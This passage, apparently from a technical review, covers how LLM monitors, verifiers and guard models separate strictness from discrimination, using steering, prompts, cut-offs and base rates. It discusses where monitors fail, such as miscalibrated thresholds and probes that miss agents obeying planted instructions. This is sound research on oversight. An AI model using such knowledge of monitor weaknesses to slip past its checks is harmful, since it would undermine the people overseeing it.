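The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, though this estimate comes from a single run. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact. A version that flagged a note if any critical fact was missing caught 24.6% of the omissions with 2.7% false alarms, for a d′ of about 1.24. The best of the eight simpler judges caught 8.3% with 6.5% false alarms, for a d′ of about 0.13.

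Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts from the transcript, which could favor the fact-by-fact judge because it works the same way. But a cruder checker with its own prompts and list of facts scored 0.817 on a larger set of notes, so the gain doesn't depend on sharing a list with the test. A physician also sided with the fact-by-fact judge on all ten disagreements examined, although the physician was one of the study's authors.

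The fact-by-fact procedure improved discrimination only for omissions. On notes with added or altered content, the fact-by-fact judge scored 0.661, while the best simpler judge scored 0.939. A list of facts from the transcript helps a judge find what is missing from a note, but an invented detail is not on the list, so checking each listed fact won't reveal it. An operator who needs to catch both kinds of error would probably need to run a simpler judge alongside the fact-by-fact one.

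### Longer reasoning

In the study of medical notes, more reasoning improved discrimination for some prompts. It raised the score for the plain prompt by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15), but for a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples it raised the score by only 0.01. The largest gain, 0.12, was for a prompt that told the judge to list the facts and check each one, which the judge had no room to do without a reasoning budget.

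With enough reasoning, this single prompt caught 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms. Its cut-off no longer worked on real notes from commercial scribes, but the prompt still outperformed the simpler judges after Fox and colleagues reset the cut-off, so its gain in discrimination carried over.

More reasoning helps only if it can find something the model missed. That fits the lack of any effect in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, where the judges already had the correct answer. Rereading the same text adds no independent evidence, and further reasoning can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. On general reasoning problems, *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that beyond about 7,000 tokens, further thinking changed answers from right to wrong more often than it corrected them.

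A higher token limit doesn't guarantee longer reasoning either. In a search task in *TimeStampEval* (2025), a model used about 600 to 850 tokens whether its limit was 1,000 or 20,000. But a limit that is too low can prevent a judge from answering at all. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes three safety judges that used up a 16-token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. With 500 tokens, they classified almost every case correctly. An operator who counted the empty replies as passes would see a judge that flagged nothing, and might blame its threshold instead of the token limit.

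There is little evidence on whether the words "check carefully" make a model reason for longer. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) has the closest test, in which GPT-OSS-20B solved maths problems under a prompt that rewarded caution or one that rewarded confident, concise answers. Its hidden reasoning was about 546 characters (roughly 100 words) longer with the cautious prompt. Some of that difference may come from the request for concise answers, since the comparison had no neutral prompt. At high reasoning effort, the model got 19 of 24 problems right with the cautious prompt and 16 with the other. At medium effort, it got 15 right with both. The cautious wording may have lengthened the reasoning, but these numbers are too small to show that it improved the answers.

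### Importance, emotion and money

Before 2025, several research groups reported that adding emotional language to a prompt improved performance, an approach known as EmotionPrompt. More recent tests have found little benefit. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put sentences expressing six emotions before questions from six benchmarks. For three models, most changes in accuracy were close to zero, and stronger wording such as "extremely afraid" added little. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), emotional additions changed factual accuracy by less than 2%.

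Zhao and colleagues got more reliable gains by training a small program to choose an emotion for each question. The program learned from questions with known answers, so its success doesn't show that an operator can improve a monitor by adding one fixed sentence.

Offers of money have done no better. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) promised 23 models payment for correct answers on eight tasks and found no detectable effect. The models were already close to perfect on some tasks, but they solved only 25% of the Sudoku puzzles and correctly counted the zeros in only 27% of the tables, so they had plenty of room to improve. These tasks involve no choice between flagging and passing, so accuracy measures ability more directly than it does for a monitor. If the promise had made the models try harder in a useful way, their accuracy should have risen.

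A motivational phrase can still change behaviour when it favours one kind of answer. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes a labelling task in which the correct response was sometimes to say that the text did not contain the answer. In these cases, GPT-5.6 Luna gave unsupported labels for people's occupations 17.0% of the time. A reward for giving an answer raised this rate to 29.3%. A threat to remove annotators with low accuracy was meant to encourage accuracy, but it also raised the rate, to 25.7%.

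This may explain an apparent conflict with *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which concludes that statements such as "you are graded on accuracy" have no effect unless the task enforces the incentive. A general appeal to accuracy gives the model no new way to be accurate, while a reward for answering indicates which response to favour.

Discouragement seems to have a stronger effect than encouragement. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested encouragement, guilt and promises of money on five older models and found no consistent improvement. But when they described a task as meaningless, the models wrote shorter answers, which another model rated as worse. They did not test monitors, but an operator has little to gain from telling a monitor that its work doesn't matter.

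### Choosing the best of many prompts

An operator who tries enough prompts will find one that looks better by chance. Suppose 20 prompts have the same true discrimination, and the operator tests each on 200 good and 200 bad cases. With hit and false-alarm rates of 84% and 16%, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.15. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring prompt's measured d′ will be about 0.28 too high on average. Using the same cases for every prompt reduces this problem but does not remove it.

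Fox and colleagues used an optimiser called GEPA, which rewrites a prompt using feedback on its mistakes and keeps the versions that score better. The best prompt for checking individual facts improved the score by 5.2 percentage points on notes from the 20 consultations used to select prompts, but it was 2.3 points worse than the original on 47 new consultations. The improvement was not statistically significant even on the notes used to select the prompt.

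The search also failed to show how useful one of its prompts was, because none of the candidates had a reasoning budget. The prompt, which won an earlier run, told the judge to list the facts and check each one. It scored only 0.549 for omissions, within the range of the simpler judges. Its value became clear only when Fox and colleagues gave the judge a large enough reasoning budget to follow it.

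## What changes inside the model when its strictness moves?

The experiments so far changed what a monitor reads and counted its verdicts. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can also change the numbers inside it. If such a change makes the model stricter without changing how well it tells good cases from bad, strictness and discrimination are at least partly separate inside the model too.

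### How steering works

A language model turns each word fragment it reads into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Steering means adding another chosen list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes several ways to find a direction. The simplest runs two contrasting prompts through the model and subtracts one set of activations from the other. Contrastive activation addition does the same with many examples, such as subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), it is unclear exactly why steering works. One hypothesis is that models represent concepts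 as directions in their activations.

In the simplest case, steering would move a threshold and do nothing else. Suppose a monitor flags a case when a weighted sum of its activations, *w·h*, exceeds a cut-off *k*. Adding α times a direction *d* gives:

*w*·(*h* + α*d*) = *w·h* + α(*w·d*)

The extra term is the same for every case, so steering has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by α(*w·d*). In real models, though, later layers process the altered activations differently from case to case, so steering could also change discrimination, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

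### Steering a verifier

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, steered models that check mathematical solutions. The verifier reads a solution divided into steps, writes a paragraph checking each step, and then names the first wrong one or reports that there is none. When Qwen3-8B made mistakes, its checking was often superficial. It repeated a faulty calculation without redoing it, or treated a quibble about wording as an error. The researchers suspected that the model was already leaning towards a verdict before it wrote the paragraph, and that its activations at the preceding paragraph break would show this.

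They had the verifier check 500 faulty solutions 16 times each and kept those it wrongly accepted at least once and correctly faulted at least once. They recorded the activations at the break before the paragraph about the wrong step, then subtracted the average before wrong acceptances from the average before right rejections to get a "strict" direction. They used 500 correct solutions to find a "lenient" direction in the same way, subtracting the average before wrong rejections from the average before right acceptances.

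The strict direction comes from contrasting two reactions to the same faulty solutions. It therefore mostly reflects that the verifier is about to reject, and contains little information about how faulty solutions differ from correct ones.

The researchers then added a multiple of one direction to the model's activations at every paragraph break while it checked new solutions, and rescaled the activations to their original overall size. On one set of problems, steering in the strict direction cut wrong acceptances by up to 33.3%, and steering in the lenient direction cut wrong rejections by up to 56.5%. The effect grew smoothly with steering strength and was largest around layer 22 of 36.

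The written checking changed too, and in one example it looked more careful. The verifier had approved a step that simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44, but with the strict direction it redid the sum and got *x* + 59. Over all the solutions, however, each direction reduced one kind of error and increased the other. The strict direction helped the verifier find more wrong steps but made it accept far fewer correct solutions.

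### Steering only some of the cases

To avoid this trade-off, Zhou and colleagues developed VerifySteer, which chooses a direction for each solution. Before the verifier starts checking, a probe uses the verifier's activations on the problem and solution to estimate the probability that the solution is correct. VerifySteer adds the strict direction if this probability is low, the lenient one if it is high, and neither if it is in between. It also adds nothing at paragraph breaks where the activations already point far enough in the chosen direction.

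Steering based on a probe's output can improve discrimination. For example, the monitor with a d′ of 2 could be paired with a probe that is right about 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. Steering would lower c to −0.5 when the probe classifies a case as bad and raise it to +0.5 when the probe classifies it as good.

| How steering chooses its direction | Hits per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | d′ |
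|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 841 | 159 | 2.00 |
| Probe that is right 80% of the time | 885 | 115 | 2.40 |
| Coin toss | 812 | 188 | 1.77 |

The last two rows use the same steering, so the gain comes entirely from the probe's information about each case. Without that information, the changing threshold only adds noise.

VerifySteer's probe reads the verifier's own activations, so the model must have represented more about the solutions than its verdicts showed. But the probe also needed labels, and for the main benchmark the researchers trained it on 7,152 solutions already marked as correct or faulty.

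### Comparison with a critical prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tried a "critical" prompt, which told the verifier to be "as critical as possible" and to recalculate or reflect on each step. The table averages their results over the four parts of ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions. The majority vote takes the most common of four verdicts, and VerifySteer is used together with the critical prompt.

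| Verifier | Method | Wrong step found | Correct solution accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Basic prompt | 12.0% | 85.5% | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt | 16.0% | 60.5% | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt, majority vote | 16.2% | 67.8% | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | VerifySteer | 19.1% | 68.8% | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic prompt | 55.2% | 82.2% | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt | 60.6% | 83.2% | 69.9 |
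| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt, majority vote | 64.3% | 82.8% | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | VerifySteer | 63.7% | 83.7% | 72.3 |

In the original results, a "true positive" is a correct solution that the verifier accepts, so one minus the true-positive rate is the false-alarm rate. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, not of precision and recall, as is usual. The results don't give a d′, because a verifier that flags a faulty solution but names the wrong step gets no credit.

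With the critical prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's rate of finding wrong steps rose 4 points, but its rate of accepting correct solutions fell 25 points. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, still rose because it depends mostly on the lower one. So F1 can rise when a verifier gets stricter, even if it counts both kinds of error. Qwen3-8B improved on both measures, which a threshold shift can't explain. It also used about 27% more computation with this prompt, so the request to recalculate may have helped more than the request to be critical.

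VerifySteer improved both percentages for both models. On Qwen3-8B, it roughly matched the majority vote with a quarter of the computation. The researchers chose which layers to steer partly by results on one of the benchmark's four parts. On the other three, steering still raised the share of wrong steps Qwen3-8B found by 2.3 percentage points over the critical prompt alone, and the share of correct solutions it accepted by 0.8 points.

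The advantage is less clear on Hard2Verify, a benchmark of competition problems. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B found 21.5% of wrong steps and accepted 76.2% of correct solutions under VerifySteer. A majority vote over eight verdicts found 18.8% and accepted 92.1%. VerifySteer has the higher F1, but many operators would prefer the vote. For FARE-20B, a model trained specifically to evaluate answers, VerifySteer raised the share of wrong steps found from 28.5% to 37.3% and the share of correct solutions accepted from 76.2% to 81.0%.

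None of the baselines used the probe without steering, for example by giving the critical prompt only to solutions that the probe flags as possibly wrong. If that worked as well as steering, steering would be unnecessary.

### Measuring the threshold against a fixed scale

Dong and colleagues tested more directly whether a threshold can move by itself. They built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in some physical situation, and gave it to 44 open models. A rule calculates the strength of the evidence for using the tool:

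evidence = |*v*| − |*v* + *e*|

Here *v* is how far the situation is from normal and *e* is the tool's effect. A very dry room has a *v* of −2. A humidifier with an effect of +2 brings the room back to normal, so the evidence is +2. An industrial dehumidifier with an effect of −3 makes the same dry room much drier, so the evidence is −3. The right answer is "yes" whenever the evidence is above zero.

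For each model, Dong and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(evidence − τ)))

The slope *a* measures discrimination, and the crossing point τ, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely, measures the threshold. A positive τ means reluctance to act. Of the 21 models whose threshold could be measured well without reasoning, 18 were reluctant. Within a model family, larger models generally had better discrimination, but size did not determine the threshold. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had thresholds of +2.18 and −1.10.

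The curve simplifies the models' behavior, because they responded to whether the evidence was positive or negative and hardly at all to its strength. In practice, τ behaves like c divided by d′, so a rise in discrimination moves τ towards zero even if c stays the same. The sign of τ and the ranking of models by τ are more reliable than its exact value.

### Training on steered answers and on correct answers

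Dong and colleagues found a steering direction by predicting each model's "yes" and "no" answers from its activations, without using the correct answers. On a separate test of when to call a tool, steering along this direction made 11 of 16 models significantly more likely to call one. In only four of those models, the effect passed all the control tests, which included steering with random directions of the same size. Discrimination (d′) stayed fairly stable, but partly because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept it within 25% of its original value.

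Their next experiment is better evidence. They trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies, then tested the models on new questions without steering. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers.

| Model | *a* after copying steered answers | τ after copying | *a* after training on correct answers | τ after correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
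| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | 2.33 → −2.11 | 0.47 → 1.09 | 2.33 → −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.88 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 1.22 | 1.88 → 0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 → 0.35 | 2.17 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 1.56 | 2.17 → −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | 3.47 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 1.16 | 3.47 → 0.08 |

Copying the steered answers moved the threshold of all four models towards acting, though the shift for gemma-3-12b was just short of significant. It did not significantly change any model's slope. The data rule out a slope change of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but not for the other two models, and Mistral-24B's slope may really have fallen.

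Dong and colleagues' results on five other benchmarks are more conclusive. They calculated AUC from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, and all 20 changes in AUC fell within a margin of 0.02. Together with the reasoning-mode results of Mazaheri and Mazaheri, this is some of the strongest evidence that a model's threshold can move while its discrimination stays the same.

d′ alone would have given the wrong answer in one of these tests. On a benchmark about whether a question contains enough information to answer, Qwen3-8B's c fell by 1.99 and its d′ rose by 0.72, which looks like a large improvement. Its AUC actually fell by 0.012. The z-ROC had a slope of 1.42, so the threshold shift raised d′ by itself.

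Training on correct answers raised discrimination. Accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, compared with one to five points from training on the steered answers. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers among similar questions, accuracy fell, so the improvement depended on correct labels. The threshold also moved. If Qwen3-8B's c had stayed the same, its steeper slope would have lowered τ from 2.33 to about 1, but τ fell to almost zero.

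The gain in discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks, where d′ rose for some models and fell for others. The threshold shift from copying steered answers appeared in all 23 combinations of model and other benchmark that the researchers could score. An operator who trains a monitor on labelled examples of one kind of fault should test it on other kinds too, because it may be no better at finding them and its threshold for them may have changed.

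Turning reasoning on produced a similar split. It significantly raised the slope in four models with up to 4 billion parameters and in none of the larger ones. In three of the larger models, it significantly lowered the threshold instead.

### From deciding to act to deciding to flag

FLIPACT tests decisions to act, not monitoring. Flagging is also an action that a model should take only when the evidence supports it, so its threshold may well move in the same way. But each FLIPACT question gives the relevant facts in a few sentences, with nothing deliberately hidden, while a monitor may have to find one bad command in a long record. The finding that thresholds can move separately is therefore more likely to apply to monitors than the sizes of the shifts are.

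Training Qwen3-8B to copy the steered answers mostly made it prefer saying "yes". It chose to act 30 points more often when "yes" meant acting, but 11 points less often when the question was reversed so that "no" meant acting. A monitor trained this way could become stricter when asked whether some work is suspicious and more lenient when asked whether it is acceptable.

Some of the shift was more general than a preference for "yes". The models also became slightly more ready to act in two benchmarks that had no "yes" answer. Dong and colleagues compared two of the models with versions trained only to prefer "yes", and the original training had the larger effect on both benchmarks.

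### Steering towards fear

The steering direction can even come from an unrelated subject. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a separate project from VerifySteer, Zhou (2026) steered a vision model that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. Research on people links fear to higher estimates of risk, so Zhou took the model's average activations on frightening scenes and subtracted its average on neutral ones, after screening out pictures of damaged buildings.

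The test used 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe. The table also shows the result of lowering the cut-off on the unsteered model's probabilities until it flagged as many buildings as the fearful model.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
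| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lower cut-off, no steering | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Adding fear lowered c by 1.5, which is more than four standard errors if we treat the conditions as separate samples. A direction for happiness had almost no effect on the number of unsafe buildings flagged. The fall in d′ is less than one standard error and depends on the unsteered model raising no false alarms. A single false alarm would have lowered that model's d′ to 1.03, the same as with fear added. With fear subtracted, the model flagged nothing, so its d′ is meaningless.

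Zhou concludes that steering preserves discrimination better than lowering the cut-off. When both methods flagged the same number of buildings, steering caught three more unsafe ones. With so few buildings, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The model works in two stages, first describing the damage and then using the description, similar cases and inspection rules to reach a verdict. Steering only the description produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings flagged, while steering only the verdict produced 6%. A shift in c can therefore begin in the description, before the model reaches a verdict. Adding and subtracting fear both raised the average severity of the damage described but moved the verdicts in opposite directions, so fear did not simply make every building look worse.

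### Does a written instruction act on the same direction?

If an instruction to be strict shifted the model's internal response to every input equally along one direction, it should mostly move the threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eight families of system prompts on 13 models. After setting other factors aside, prompt family accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variation in c (threshold) and 8.0% in d′ (discrimination). Both effects were statistically significant, so the prompts also changed discrimination. The true difference between the effects may be smaller than these figures suggest, because noise hides real changes in d′ more than real changes in c.

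Similar effects on verdicts don't prove that prompts and steering work the same way inside the model. A direct test would record a monitor's activations under strict and lenient prompts and check whether they differ along the steering direction. It would then remove the activations' component along that direction while keeping the strict prompt. If the extra strictness disappeared, the prompt must have acted through that direction. None of the three steering studies ran this test. VerifySteer added to the effect of the critical prompt, but that could happen whether the two acted on the same direction or different ones.

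One result from Dong and colleagues makes a single, general strictness direction less likely. They changed "wise" to "unwise" in the question and looked for the direction again. In three Qwen models, the cosine between the old and new directions was between −0.03 and 0.06, so the two were almost unrelated (1 means the same direction, 0 no overlap and −1 the opposite direction). "Be strict" may also act differently in different prompts.

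A written instruction can also name a fact to look up or specify how to treat different kinds of case, which adding one direction everywhere can't do. In that respect, a good checklist is more like VerifySteer's probe than its strict direction. We don't know how often a plain request for care has this effect. The steering results come from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the much larger models that many operators use as monitors.

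## Should a monitor's threshold be set by wording or by a number?

Few operators can steer a monitor's activations, but many can change a cut-off and check the effect on labelled cases beforehand. A number is the obvious choice when the monitor returns a good score and the request for strictness means "require less evidence", but often neither condition is met.

### Which monitors respond to wording

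Wording can't adjust a probe or a classifier that scores a fixed list of harms, because neither takes instructions. OpenAI's moderation model is a classifier of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it takes text or images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. If an operator added "be extra careful" to a message, the model would presumably treat the words as part of the message. To make the model stricter, the operator has to ignore the built-in flags and apply a lower cut-off to the scores.

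Wording can matter for guard models that take a written policy as input along with the conversation. *SafePyramid* (2026) explains that these models are attractive because an organisation can change what they flag by editing the policy instead of retraining them. This works only if the model applies the policy as written.

*LPG* (2026) tested this on three small models. Without a policy, their F1 scores fell from 27–57% to below 6%, because they labelled almost everything safe. They clearly needed a policy, but it might have served only as a general signal to look for violations. A second test therefore removed only the rule that a violating case had broken, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of these cases, and in 82% with reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard model, did so in only 36%. It may have learned in training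 what violations usually look like and kept flagging cases that fit the pattern. An operator who relaxed one rule in DynaGuard's policy would often see no change in its verdicts.

In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) compared strict and loose policies on the same material. Their benchmark has 4,000 test items, half of them user prompts and half chatbot responses, which people sorted into five levels of severity with help from a language model. Everything above the lowest level counts as bad under the strict policy, but only the top two levels do under the loose one. For open guard models, the researchers used separate validation cases to choose the best cut-off for each policy. For closed models such as GPT-5, they wrote each policy into the prompt.

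Neither tuned cut-offs nor written policies gave steady results. From its best policy to its worst, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts dropped by 19.2% with tuned cut-offs, and GPT-5's dropped by more than 8% with written policies. The models differ too, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches. F1 is also misleading here because it depends on the share of bad items, which is half under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. That difference alone would lower the best possible F1 of a monitor with a d′ of 2 from 84% to 74%.

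A more serious problem is that a guard model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" gives the probability that an item is unsafe, not how harmful it is. An obvious but minor insult might get 0.99, while a veiled request for help with a serious crime gets 0.6. If an operator raises the cut-off to 0.8 to allow insults, the monitor will let the request through and still block the insult.

Ding and colleagues therefore trained a model called FlexGuard to rate severity from 0 to 100. A written rubric defines five bands of 20 points, and the suggested cut-offs for the strict, moderate and loose policies are 20, 40 and 60. They report that FlexGuard was more accurate than existing models and lost less accuracy when the policy changed. It still depends on wording, because the rubric defines what the scores mean, but an operator can change the cut-off without rewriting any text.

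### Where the cut-off should sit

The best cut-off depends on how rare bad cases are and how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of monitored cases that are bad. Let *b*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) be the heights of the bad and good humps at score *x*. The likelihood ratio, *b*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), measures how much more typical the score is of a bad case than of a good one.

Flagging the case costs something only if it is good, and passing it costs something only if it is bad. The expected cost of passing is therefore proportional to *p* × *b*(*x*) × (cost of a miss), and the expected cost of flagging to (1 − *p*) × *g*(*x*) × (cost of a false alarm). Flagging is cheaper when the first product is larger, which means when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

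β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

In the equal-width normal model, we can measure scores in standard deviations from the midpoint between the humps. The good hump is then centred at −d′/2 and the bad one at +d′/2, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio works out as d′ × *x*. The monitor should flag when d′ × *x* is greater than ln β, so the best cut-off is:

c = ln β / d′

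Suppose one case in 1,000 is bad and a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. Then β = 999/100 = 9.99 and ln β is about 2.30, which gives a c of 1.15 for a monitor with a d′ of 2. The monitor's threshold for flagging should therefore be higher than neutral, even though misses are more harmful. The neutral setting (c = 0) would be right only if a miss did 999 times as much harm as a false alarm.

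The rule is simpler for a monitor whose score is an accurate probability that the case is bad. It should flag a case whenever that probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. In the example, this threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. An operator who uses the natural-looking cut-off of 50% is treating the two errors as equally bad.

If the score distributions have different widths, the likelihood-ratio rule still holds but the formula for c does not. The operator can then try every cut-off on labelled cases without assuming a shape for the distributions, reweight the results to the real base rate, and keep the cut-off with the lowest expected loss.

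### When one case in a thousand is bad

The table applies these numbers to a million cases, of which 1,000 are bad. Each false alarm has a weight of 1 and each miss has a weight of 100.

| Monitor and setting | Bad cases caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 100,000 |
| d′ = 2, c = 0 | 841 | 158,500 | 0.5% | 174,400 |
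| d′ = 2, c = 1.15 | 440 | 15,700 | 2.7% | 71,700 |
| d′ = 2, 1% false alarms | 372 | 9,990 | 3.6% | 72,800 |
| d′ = 3, 1% false alarms | 750 | 9,990 | 7.0% | 35,000 |

At the neutral setting, the total cost is higher with the monitor than without it. An operator who thought bad cases were ten times as common as they are would choose almost exactly this setting, so a poor estimate of the base rate can greatly increase the total cost. Small mistakes near the best setting have little effect. For example, moving from 1.6% false alarms to 1% changes the total cost by less than 2%.

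Even at a sensible threshold, almost all flags are wrong. The monitor with a d′ of 2 would have to miss more than 98% of the bad cases for half of its flags to be right, so no wording or cut-off can make it both trustworthy and useful on its own. Raising d′ from 2 to 3 doubles the number of bad cases it catches at the same false-alarm rate, but most flags are still wrong.

Operators rarely know how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so many choose a limit on the false alarm rate instead. That limit still implies a ratio between the two. At this base rate, a 1% limit for a monitor with a d′ of 2 is the best choice if a miss is about 70 times as bad as a false alarm. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on a limit that someone picked because it was a round number.

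How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything it flags to a more accurate one. A flag at the first stage leads to a second look instead of a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable there. If sending a good case to the second stage is a tenth as bad as refusing it, the best c for the first stage in the example falls from 1.15 to about 0.

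The second stage needs a different threshold from the first because the first stage changes its base rate. With a d′ of 2 and a 1% false-alarm rate at the first stage, 3.6% of the cases it passes on are bad, compared with 0.1% of raw traffic. If the second stage also has a d′ of 2 and its errors are unrelated to the first stage's, its best c is about −0.66, whereas on raw traffic it would be +1.15. Giving both stages the same instruction, such as "be careful about false alarms", would be wrong for at least one of them.

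A miss can also do more harm in some cases than in others. In a letter about its video generator Sora, OpenAI said it enforces "much stricter thresholds" for sexual, violent or self-harm content when it judges the subject of a video to be under 18. A numerical cut-off makes such a policy easy to apply if the monitor can tell which group a case belongs to.

### A high AUC and a weak alarm

A good AUC does not guarantee good performance at the low false-alarm rates that rare faults require. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested this on monitors that combine a probe with a model that reads only the visible text. For each task, Gao used one group of good cases to set the cut-off, aiming for 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within 5% or 10%. Gao then measured the results on new cases.

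| What the monitor predicts | AUC | 5% limit: false alarms, hits | 10% limit: false alarms, hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Whether a chatbot will refuse | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | No cut-off | No cut-off |

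In the first row, the monitor caught only 64.2% of the high-stakes requests, but it raised false alarms on just 0.7% of the others, far below the 5% it was allowed. Under the equal-width model, an AUC of 0.957 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.43. Such a monitor would catch about 78% at a 5% false-alarm rate and 48% at 0.7%, so Gao's monitor caught more high-stakes requests than the model predicts at its actual false-alarm rate. Its cut-off was too high because Gao had only 69 good cases to set it with and had to leave a wide margin.

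To see why the margin is needed, suppose the operator sets the cut-off at the highest score among *m* good cases. This cut-off will produce more than 5% false alarms only if all *m* scores fall in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power *m*. That probability drops below 5% at 59 cases. A 1% limit requires 299 cases, and the 0.1% limit in the tests of Constitutional Classifiers++ requires about 3,000. The web-agent task had only 23 suitable good cases, so Gao's procedure did not set a cut-off. A monitor that raises no alarms for this reason has a false-alarm rate of zero, but that rate is not evidence of its quality.

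More cases would not have prevented every miss. Gao had 372 good cases for predicting refusals. Even without a safety margin, a cut-off set for 5% false alarms caught only 74.8% of the refusals using the probe alone, so most of the remaining misses came from overlap between the scores of good cases and refusals.

The third row shows a cut-off failing on new data. An agent has just read a document or message containing a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The cut-off meant to give 10% false alarms gave 20.0% on the new data. With the probe alone, the rate was 18.7%, and Gao calculates that a rate at least that high would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time if the new cases resembled the old ones. The test used different user tasks, which was apparently enough to shift the scores.

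Gao counted a false alarm in that test if the monitor flagged any safe attempt among ten at the same task. This way of counting matters for agents because a monitor may check them many times during one job. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the errors are independent, a harmless job with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate for the whole job at 5% would require a rate of about 0.5% per check.

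A different version of the probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 on this task when Gao compared individual attempts. At the cut-off for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. Gao had required 40 cases in advance, but the two missing cases are unlikely to explain why the probe caught none.

Adding the probe still helped in Gao's first task, raising the hit rate at the 5% limit from 37.8% for the text model alone to 64.2%. But AUC can be a poor guide to which probe to use. In one exploratory test, training a probe for low false-alarm rates lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its hit rate at the 10% limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach made performance worse at the 5% limit, so it is not reliable.

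### Twenty-one graders at a school software company

LLM judges in regular use often have the problem shown in the base-rate table. MagicSchool sells AI tools to schools and uses LLM judges to check the tools' output for faults such as bias, factual errors or answers that do too much of a student's work. Each flag takes up an analyst's time but doesn't block anything. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe how the company dealt with many false alarms. Over six months, its judges had flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million outputs, and a second model disagreed with 94% of those flags.

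The team softened the rubrics, for example by telling graders to pass a response if the violation was a judgement call. It also chose a model for each grader separately. It ran some graders up to five times on the same response and raised a main alert only if the response failed every run.

On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, the number of flags from 21 graders fell from 4,002 to 88. The team confirmed 24 of the earlier flags and 43 of the later ones as real faults, so the share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. A higher threshold alone would have reduced the number of real faults found, so the new graders, taken together, must also discriminate better.

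The new wording may not be the cause. Of the 43 confirmed faults, 30 came from two graders, one for malformed responses and one for responses that break off early. The first got no softer wording and still ran only once. Its main change was a switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4. The second also moved to GPT-5.4 and had one change of wording. The drop in false alarms is harder to attribute to a single change. The grader for shallow answers went from flagging 54.7% of the benchmark to 0.12%, but it got three rubric changes and a panel of five runs at the same time.

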